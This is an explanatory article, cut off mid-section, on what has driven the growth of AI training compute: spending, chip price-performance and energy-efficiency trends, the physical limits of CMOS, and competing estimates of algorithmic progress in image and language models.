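# Hardware efficiency and algorithmic progress in AI compute, and how specialised hardware has fared against Moore's law

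## What drives the growth of AI compute?

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers carry out to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The amount that goes into the largest systems has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. Developers have achieved this by spending more on chips, buying chips that do more work per dollar and per joule, and finding methods that need less arithmetic for the same result. Almost all of this work runs on one family of digital silicon chips, which improved quickly and steadily for decades. Over the same period, engineers have built rival machines, some designed for a single task and some based on different physical principles, hoping that a large enough initial advantage would let them overtake ordinary chips. Whether they succeed depends partly on how fast ordinary chips, and the software that runs on them, improve in the meantime.

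### Units and terms

AI compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that can include fractions. Engineers rate a chip's speed in FLOP per second, while a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts both pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a large body of data, and fine-tuning, the later adjustment. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps records of AI models and hardware, lists a University of Montreal vision network from May 2010 at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. It estimates that xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a trillion times as much.

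In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin expresses training compute as training time × number of processors × peak speed per processor × utilisation. Utilisation is the share of time the processors spend doing arithmetic rather than waiting for data from memory or from one another. In practice, she puts it at 30 to 75 per cent at best.

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, so a more expensive chip can still have better price-performance. Energy efficiency is the number of operations, or of finished tasks, per joule. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, leading chips gain roughly 40 per cent in energy efficiency each year, close enough to the gain in price-performance that the power draw per dollar of chips has stayed about flat. For these chips, the trend in price-performance is therefore a fair guide to the trend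 in energy efficiency. A machine built on other principles might do much better on one measure than on the other.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed for a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are uncertain, but most are several-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress", because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

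### Why the factors multiply

These definitions combine into an identity:

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The middle term depends on price-performance, and also on how long the chips run and how well their owner keeps them busy.

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on training a model, and each dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, so the run uses 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later the laboratory triples its budget, new chips deliver 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, and a better training method halves the number of operations needed. The second run uses 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each operation does the work of two old ones, so effective compute is 9 × 10²⁵, nine times the first year's figure. The gains multiply because the new chips provide more operations for every dollar of the larger budget, and the better method makes each of those operations more productive.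 Adding the three gains (200, 50 and 100 per cent) would give only 4.5-fold growth.

Because the factors multiply, the credit each one gets depends on which change one counts first. The new chips add 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations on the original budget but 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the tripled budget. Logarithms remove this dependence by turning the product into a sum: log 9 = log 3 + log 1.5 + log 2. Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the total, which gives 50 per cent to spending, 18 per cent to chips and 32 per cent to the method. Yearly rates can be compared in the same way. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 4 times a year is twice as fast as growth of 2 times a year, because it is two doublings instead of one.

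Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, made an early use of the identity on real data in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They split the 300,000 into Moore's law and a remainder made up of money and the use of many chips in parallel. At a doubling every two years, Moore's law supplies only a factor of 8 over six years, which leaves a factor of more than 37,000 for the remainder. They called this part of their paper speculative because effective compute depends on an experiment nobody ran. It compares the compute used to train a 2018 model with the compute needed to enlarge a 2012 model, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas, until it performed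 as well. They also applied the 25-fold figure, which came from image recognition, to other kinds of system.

The identity also treats algorithmic efficiency as one number that holds at every scale, which is often false. Some innovations yield larger gains when more compute is used. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A laboratory that only uses more compute will then appear to have made algorithmic progress. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, sharply cuts the compute that researchers count for the small model. But unlike a true gain in efficiency, it does not let a laboratory build a more capable model with its largest compute budget.

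### CMOS, Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Operations per dollar rose for decades mainly because manufacturers made transistors, the electrical switches on a chip, smaller. The dominant way of arranging them, CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), pairs two types of transistor so that, when the circuit is at rest, one of each pair is off and almost no current flows. The Computer History Museum's *1963* credits the idea to Frank Wanlass, who presented it with C. T. Sah, his colleague at the American chip maker Fairchild. Early CMOS was slow, and its first mass uses were battery-powered goods such as digital watches. It became more attractive when heat became a problem for the rival nMOS technology, which used only one type of transistor. By the 1980s nMOS chips drew more than 10 watts, and a CMOS processor needed roughly a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one, according to Horowitz,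 Alon and colleagues in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts how Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and projected that the number of components per chip would double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The industry then took the forecast as a target, which helped make it come true. Moore's original claim was also about cost, because he counted components on the chip that had the lowest cost per component. Constantin reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, so the law stalled by that measure, although density kept rising. People also use "Moore's law" loosely for the steady improvement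 of ordinary chips, much of which depended on a second trend.

Robert Dennard and colleagues described it in 1974. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so that a chip can hold more of them, and run them faster, without getting hotter. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the arithmetic. Shrink every dimension and every voltage by a factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation. Then:

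- κ² times as many gates (the small circuits that perform logic) fit in the same area, about twice as many
- each gate switches κ times faster, so the clock can run κ times faster
- the capacitance of each gate, its capacity to store charge, falls by κ
- the square of the supply voltage falls by κ²

Power per unit of area is the product of gate density, capacitance, clock rate and voltage squared. It changes by a factor of κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1, so it stays constant. The chip does about 2.7 times as much switching for the same power. Real processors never followed the rule exactly. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the 1980s, and designers later raised clock rates faster than the rule allowed, so power density rose.

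The rule failed because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and the current it leaks when off grows exponentially as that threshold drops. The scale of this effect depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Horowitz and colleagues, writing as the rule was failing, explain that leakage had become too large for the threshold to be lowered further, and that lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold reduces speed. With voltage fixed, the last term in the product becomes 1 and power density doubles with each generation, or rises 1.4-fold if the clock rate is also fixed.

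Thompson and Spanuth, in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, date the end of Dennard scaling to 2004 or 2005, and clock speeds have been roughly flat since then. Annual improvement in ordinary processors fell from a peak of 48 per cent, which compounds to 50-fold in a decade, to 8 per cent between 2008 and 2013, a rate that takes a decade to double performance. Transistors kept shrinking, but designers had to find ways to use them that did not depend on a faster clock.

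### Four kinds of hardware

A general-purpose processor, such as a laptop's central processing unit (CPU), runs any program reasonably well. Because it is designed to do many kinds of calculation fast, it does none of them as fast as possible.

A specialised processor trades some generality for speed or energy efficiency on certain tasks. The most specialised type is the application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which is designed for a single application.

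Analogue hardware computes with continuous physical quantities, such as voltages, instead of digital bits. For example, the current through a resistor equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so the circuit performs division without digital logic.

Probabilistic hardware uses physical randomness, such as electrical noise, to draw samples from a probability distribution the user has programmed. An ordinary digital chip has to imitate randomness with arithmetic, which may take many operations per sample.

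Most AI now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are specialised processors that serve a wide range of tasks. Thompson and Spanuth found that a typical GPU runs at about a third of the clock rate of a central processing unit (CPU) but performs about 100 times as many calculations in each cycle. This makes GPUs well suited to work that splits into many parallel pieces, such as training neural networks, but slower than CPUs on work that does not. *AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly defines AI chips as fast and efficient at AI calculations but less so at others. GPUs from the American company Nvidia have been the established choice for AI since about 2012, so a new AI chip has to beat a processor that is already specialised.

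### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI progress often conflate three questions that have different answers: what has driven the growth in raw compute, what has driven the growth in capability, and what could speed up either one.

Raw compute has grown mainly because developers spent more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold overall. An Epoch AI summary page gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 for the annual factor. Training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Dividing compute growth by cost growth implies that operations per dollar rise by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the dashboard's figure of 1.49 for AI chips since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts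 for about 78 per cent of the growth in compute and cheaper operations for about 22 per cent. This split is rough because the compute and cost trends may not cover exactly the same models and years.

Another analysis by Epoch AI splits the growth since 2018 by physical quantity instead of by dollars. The number of chips per training run grew 1.69 times a year, training time 1.53 times, and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, give the shares as about 40 per cent for more chips, 33 per cent for longer runs and 27 per cent for better chips. More chips and longer runs both cost money and together account for 73 per cent, so the two methods roughly agree. They measure slightly different things, because a faster chip usually costs more and the physical split attributes all of its extra speed to hardware.

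Capability rises with effective compute, but not in proportion. According to Constantin's summary of a scaling law that OpenAI found in 2020, ten times the compute lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by about 11 per cent. A 10,000-fold increase would lower it by about 37 per cent. Capability also doesn't always move with training compute. The score of the best models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Models without that training gained 6 points a year. A new training method, together with the extra computation that reasoning models use while answering, explains the difference better than raw training compute, which excludes that extra computation. Scale-dependent innovations make the causes harder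 to separate, because the new design and the money to run it at scale produce the gain jointly.

Past shares of growth are a weak guide to the future, because some of its sources may run short. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worth their cost, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied a third of the growth, so growth would then slow unless developers added chips faster. Spending is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the compute spending of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is growing 4 times a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But growth of 3.5 times a year for five more years would multiply the cost of a training run by more than 500. The supply of chips is also a limit, since the computing power sold each quarter is growing only 2.5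 times a year, and training runs cannot outgrow the world's stock of chips indefinitely.

Algorithmic progress might accelerate if AI systems take over more of the research. Epoch AI considers a runaway acceleration possible but doubts it, partly because scale-dependent innovations help only when training compute also grows. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that laboratories buy more chips when algorithms become more efficient, because each chip is then more useful. If so, a change in one of the identity's three factors can change another.

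Hardware has contributed the smaller part of the growth in raw compute, but that share reflects how fast chips have improved in the past and doesn't limit what a much better chip could do. A chip that delivered ten times as many operations per dollar would have the same effect as a tenfold budget. Frontier training compute grows 5 times a year, so this would equal about 17 months of growth if the chip were ready today. If it took several years to develop, the GPUs it had to beat would improve in the meantime.

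## How fast do AI chips improve, and how much room is left?

How much GPUs will improve while engineers develop a rival depends on where past gains came from and how close digital chips are to their physical limits.

### Price-performance and energy efficiency

Epoch AI measures price-performance from sales records. For each quarter, it divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It calculates performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits per value shows no gain. The fitted trend rises by 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent a year, so the exact rate depends on the method.

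Average performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, because most spending went to Nvidia's H100, whose price barely fell. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, entered the sales data in the last quarter of 2024 and made up 79 per cent of spending a year later. Its two main versions, the GB200 and GB300, offer 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the average roughly doubled each year as their share of spending grew.

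The rate is similar over a longer period. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but performs about 200 times as well. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, also a gain of 49 per cent a year. Epoch AI earlier estimated that price-performance for GPUs used in machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40 per cent a year.

These prices include Nvidia's profit, so competition could lower them without any advance in engineering. Google's AI chip, the TPU, looks far cheaper in the same data, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers rather than a market price.

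Energy efficiency has kept pace, improving by about 40 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers.

### Why useful work can grow faster than raw compute

Chips that run language models often fall short of their peak operations per second because they have to wait for data. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, the numbers it learned in training, and each takes up one byte. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, can read 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so reading all the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token (a word or part of a word) is two operations per weight, which takes 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. With a single user, the arithmetic units would therefore be busy less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

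Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. But the chip must also store and reread intermediate results for each conversation, known as the key-value cache. AI agents working through long tasks build up very long conversations. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that the caches for these conversations fill the GPU's fast memory and force operators to move some of the data to slower memory. A chip with larger or faster memory, or faster links to other chips, can serve more agents even if it can't do more arithmetic per second.

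The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026. Both figures include the purchase of more chips. They differ because Li measured the first with an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Each unit of raw compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

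Comparisons between single systems give larger ratios. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once, per megawatt, while maintaining set minimum speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for a GB300 system and 2,600 for the older H200, a 24-fold difference. On another benchmark, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 has an advantage of up to 15 times on one model and up to 80 times on a larger one, and that its successor, Vera Rubin, has up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt.

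These ratios are poor guides to the general rate of improvement. They compare whole systems, including the software and the links between chips, and they depend heavily on the speed each user demands. NVIDIA's 30-fold figure applies at 160 tokens per second per user. If an older system can serve very few users at that speed, the ratio becomes very large, though the two systems might be much closer at a lower speed. Still, the benchmarks show that a rival chip that does arithmetic cheaply but has ordinary memory could run agents poorly.

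### Where Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain came from

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), breaks down the rise in the peak speed of the company's single GPUs at inference, the running of a trained model. Peak speed rose about 5,000-fold, from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. Dally's five factors multiply to 4,800. The yearly rates and shares below follow from his figures, with shares on a logarithmic scale.

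| Source of gain | Gain over 12 years | Gain per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32× | 33% | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 23% | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 3× | 10% | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 6% | 8% |
| Die size | 2× | 6% | 8% |
| All five | 4,800× | 103% | 100% |

The largest gain came from using numbers with fewer bits. The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers, and the B200 can work with 4-bit ones. The simplest way to multiply two numbers is to multiply every bit of one by every bit of the other, so the work grows with roughly the square of their length. According to Dally (2023), *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process, and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. Shorter numbers also need less memory and less energy to move, which matters because reading a 32-bit number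 from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, about 200 times as much as multiplying it.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding. Engineers reduce the rounding error by giving each small group of numbers, typically 16 to 64, its own scale factor, so that the 16 values cover that group's range.

The second gain came from instructions that do more work. Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction. A single 16-bit multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, uses only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead takes 95 per cent of the energy. Nvidia's matrix instruction multiplies two small grids of numbers at once. Its arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, as much as 73 separate multiply-adds,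 but the 30-picojoule overhead occurs only once and falls to 21 per cent of the total. Doing the same arithmetic with separate instructions would take about 2,300 picojoules, 16 times the matrix instruction's 140. Heat limits how much work a chip can do, so designers can turn most of that saving into speed.

The manufacturing process, which determines how small and efficient the transistors are, contributed much less. Dally credits a factor of 3 to Nvidia's move from a process named 28 nanometres to one named 4 nanometres. Six two-year generations of Dennard scaling, each with twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, would have given about 500 times as much switching for the same power. The factor of 3 probably understates what manufacturers contributed, since smaller transistors also made room for the extra arithmetic units that the matrix instructions use. Dally's split is one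 engineer's judgement, and the credit could be divided in other ways.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. In Nvidia's version, developers set the two least important of every four weights to zero. Because this pattern is fixed in advance, the chip can skip half the multiplications, which doubles its peak speed, but only for models prepared this way.

The last factor is the amount of silicon. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and its size is limited by the area that circuit-printing machines can cover at once. The B200 joins two dies of the maximum size and runs them as one GPU. That doubles the operations per chip, but it also roughly doubles the amount of silicon to pay for and the power the chip needs.

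### Why peak figures flatter

Chip performance doubles every year in Dally's series, but the series counts a 4-bit operation in 2024 as equal to a 32-bit operation in 2012. Rahman's Epoch AI analysis, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, held the number format fixed at 16 bits and found that performance grew 36 per cent a year.

The same adjustment reconciles the energy figures. Dally reports that energy efficiency improved 1,250-fold, or 81 per cent a year. This is less than the 5,000-fold gain in speed because each GPU now draws about four times as much power. Dividing 1,250 by the factor of 32 for number formats leaves a 39-fold gain, or 36 per cent a year, close to Epoch AI's 40 per cent.

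Smaller number formats benefit anyone whose model still works with them. But rival chips can use them too, so they do not give GPUs an exclusive advantage the way a better manufacturing process or a large body of software might.

Software improvements also complicate comparisons between generations. In training tests on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, had been two and a half years earlier. But over that period Nvidia's engineers had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast through software alone. The H100 was perhaps 2.7 times as fast as the improved A100, somewhat below the 3.2-fold rise in peak inference speed.

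### Which gains can happen again?

Several of Dally's factors are nearly used up. Number formats have been halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can be halved only twice more, to a single bit. Each further halving would make it harder to keep models accurate. Matrix instructions have already removed most of the overhead they were designed to remove. Removing the rest would cut the energy for a 16-bit matrix instruction from 140 to 110 picojoules, a gain of less than 1.3-fold. Nvidia can join more than two dies, but buyers would pay for the extra silicon and electricity.

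Dally still expects another factor of 10 from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient models. Improvement of 40 per cent a year would reach a factor of 10 in about seven years.

An Nvidia research chip offers some evidence that energy efficiency can still improve. It reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule on inputs that were half zeros, which is about four times the H100's efficiency after allowing for the difference in format. But the chip measured only 0.15 square millimetres, and it reached that figure at its lowest voltage, 0.46 volts, where its clock ran at a small fraction of its top speed. A full-sized chip run that slowly would need far more silicon for the same output, so some of the remaining gains in energy efficiency would make price-performance worse.

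### The physical ceiling

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient digital chips could ever become. They added up the energy that a chip must spend on one 4-bit operation:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first term covers switching transistors on and off, and the second covers charging the wires between them. The researchers left out leakage, the problem that ended Dennard scaling, because FinFETs, a newer type of transistor, have cut it by orders of magnitude. They then gave each quantity a range, from what the chip industry already expects to what physics might allow.

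| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Thermodynamic minimum plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | Design of a 4-bit multiplier, plus control circuits |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | From a tenfold improvement to today's value |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the projected transistor spacing |
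| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one per switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Circuit studies and an industry roadmap |

The lower figure of 30 switches is based on a simple 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, only around a tenth of which switch at any moment. Real chips need many more transistors for control. When every quantity is set to the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and wires use similar amounts of energy per operation, 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules respectively.

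Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from these ranges, allowing for possible correlations between some quantities. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. For comparison with the H100, they converted this to 16-bit operations by dividing by 16, the square of the fourfold difference in number length. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

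The thermodynamic minimum in the table is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 or 1, into one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the lost uncertainty to reappear as heat in the surroundings. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature (300 kelvin). A transistor running close to this limit would often flip by accident, so Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times more energy.

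If an operation takes 300 switches, the middle of the range, and each erases one bit, the Landauer limit would allow about 10¹⁸ operations per joule, some 250 times the estimated ceiling for CMOS. Reliability and the wires account for most of that gap. The Landauer limit applies only to computation that erases information. Reversible circuits, which recover the energy stored in their transistors instead of discarding it as heat, could in principle use less energy than the limit requires. Ho and colleagues exclude these circuits, along with analogue and optical computing and chips that compute inside their memory, so their ceiling does not apply to many proposed alternatives to the GPU.

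### How long the room lasts

At 40 per cent a year, a 207-fold improvement takes about 16 years. Counting from early 2023, when buyers were already spending heavily on the H100, chips would reach the ceiling around 2039, or about 12 years from the end of 2026 if they have kept to the trend. Lowering or raising the ceiling by one standard deviation would move the date to about 2034 or 2043. Ho and colleagues also cite a slower historical trend, a doubling every 2.7 years, which would take about 21 years to reach the same ceiling.

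Progress could slow well before then, because the central estimate assumes improvements that nobody has yet shown how to manufacture. The least favourable values for the wires come from the industry's roadmap, which projects that by 2037 transistor spacing will have shrunk only from 48 to 38 nanometres and wire capacitance will not have fallen. With those values and 300 switches per operation, the formula gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, which is only 11 times the H100's efficiency, or seven years of progress at 40 per cent a year. The result depends heavily on the number of switches, so designers could still gain a lot by removing control circuits, even if manufacturing stalls.

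Better manufacturing can still make chips denser and more energy-efficient. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) describes a chip technology that IBM presented in June 2026 and named 0.7 nanometres. It fits nearly twice as many transistors into the same area as the 2-nanometre chip that IBM showed in 2021, and it is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient. The efficiency gain is at most 11 per cent a year over those five years, close to the 10 per cent that Dally's figures imply for improvements in the manufacturing process. IBM bonded two wafers so that one layer of transistors sits above another. Stacking alone could account for nearly all of the increase in density, which suggests that the transistors shrank very little. IBM hopes to begin production within five years.

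On their own, process gains of this size would take more than 50 years to deliver a 207-fold improvement. The 40 per cent trend can continue only if most of the gain comes from design, as it has since 2012.

Falling chip prices could keep making computing cheaper after chips stop becoming more energy-efficient, but the cost of electricity would limit the savings. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free while their efficiency and the price of electricity stayed the same, the total cost of computing would fall about 11-fold.

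## How fast do AI algorithms improve?

Researchers can look up a chip's speed and price, but they have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing models of different ages. Their central estimates of how much it reduces the compute needed for a given result range from about 1.6-fold to nearly 60-fold a year. Over three years, the lowest rate would cut that compute 4-fold and the highest about 185,000-fold. The estimates differ partly because of noise and partly because researchers are measuring different things.

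### Two ways of measuring

The simpler method holds performance fixed. Researchers choose a level, such as a given test score, and list the models that reached it. They keep each model that used less training compute than any before it, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. If the first model to reach the score used 10²⁵ FLOP and a model two years later used 10²³, the compute required fell 100-fold, or 10-fold a year.

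This method needs few assumptions about how compute turns into performance, but it leaves very few models to work with. Because only record-setting models count, a single model with underestimated compute can determine the whole trend. A first model that used more compute than it needed also distorts the trend by starting it too high. Anson Ho, who surveyed the field for Epoch AI in February 2026, found trends that implied gains of 30,000 times a year, and he treats them as outliers.

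The other method fits an equation to many models at once, including those that set no record. A simple version is:

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and b stands for everything else, chiefly better algorithms and data. Researchers estimate k from models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. They then calculate b for every model and measure how fast it rises. If b rises by 0.3 in a year and k is also 0.3, the rise matches the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. If k is 0.6, the same rise matches only a 3.2-fold increase, so an error in k distorts the estimate of progress.

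Capability is also hard to track on any one test, because the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. A model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal, and its score approaches 0 or 100 per cent as the gap widens. This lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, if overlapping results from other models link the tests.

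*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers' own methods produced differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability, while the progress that all developers shared came to only 7.5-fold. Statistical estimates often leave out these differences by treating software quality as depending only on the date. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most compute, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low, because some of the gain from better methods will be counted as a gain from compute. If laboratories with weak methods use more compute to make up for them, the estimate will be too high. Ho accepts that his own earlier estimate of a threefold gain every year could be up to nine times too fast for this reason. At that extreme, the threefold gain would take nine years.

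Fixed-performance lines measure catch-up, or how soon developers can match an existing capability with less compute. These developers know that the capability is achievable, and they can train on the output of the model that reached it first. A laboratory at the frontier has no better model to copy, so the rate of catch-up may overstate how much more capability it can get from a given amount of compute.

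### Estimates since 2012

Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year.

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

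The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated a much higher rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It drew a trend line for each of 12 levels of an index that averages ten tests, and the slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The median was 16-fold, and an average on a logarithmic scale, with subjective weights for each level, was 57-fold.

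The steepest line began with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. A commenter on MIRI's post argued that the high average came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When MIRI's researcher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection.

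The reader also objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, which exaggerates progress, and that the analysis leaves out the compute that reasoning models use while answering. These objections were harder to dismiss. Still, individual comparisons show that newer models can quickly catch up with older ones using less training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year.

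Ho, Denain and colleagues had also tried the fixed-performance lines that MIRI uses and got a median improvement of about 10× a year, but they considered them less reliable than their statistical model. MIRI replies that the group's main estimate of k used only 12 models, all from three generations of Llama, but MIRI's own method also relies on little data.

In Ho's survey, published estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining range from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. His best guess, which also includes post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Post-training is the stage after pretraining in which developers fine-tune a model and teach it to reason. One comparison in the survey implies a lower rate, a factor of 2 to 5 a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice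 test of general knowledge.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of algorithmic progress of about 2.5 times a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, because he mainly needs to know how efficiently trained models run. He divides the rest equally among the image-classification estimate, the 2.7-fold language estimate and a figure of 1.1 times a year for innovations that help equally at every scale. The result depends on those weights, and the quantities it averages need not grow at the same rate.

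| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification, from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| MIRI | Catch-up with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–57× | 2–200× (judgement) |
| Ho's survey for Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
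| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

### Which inventions produced the gains?

Ho himself finds the high estimates puzzling. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

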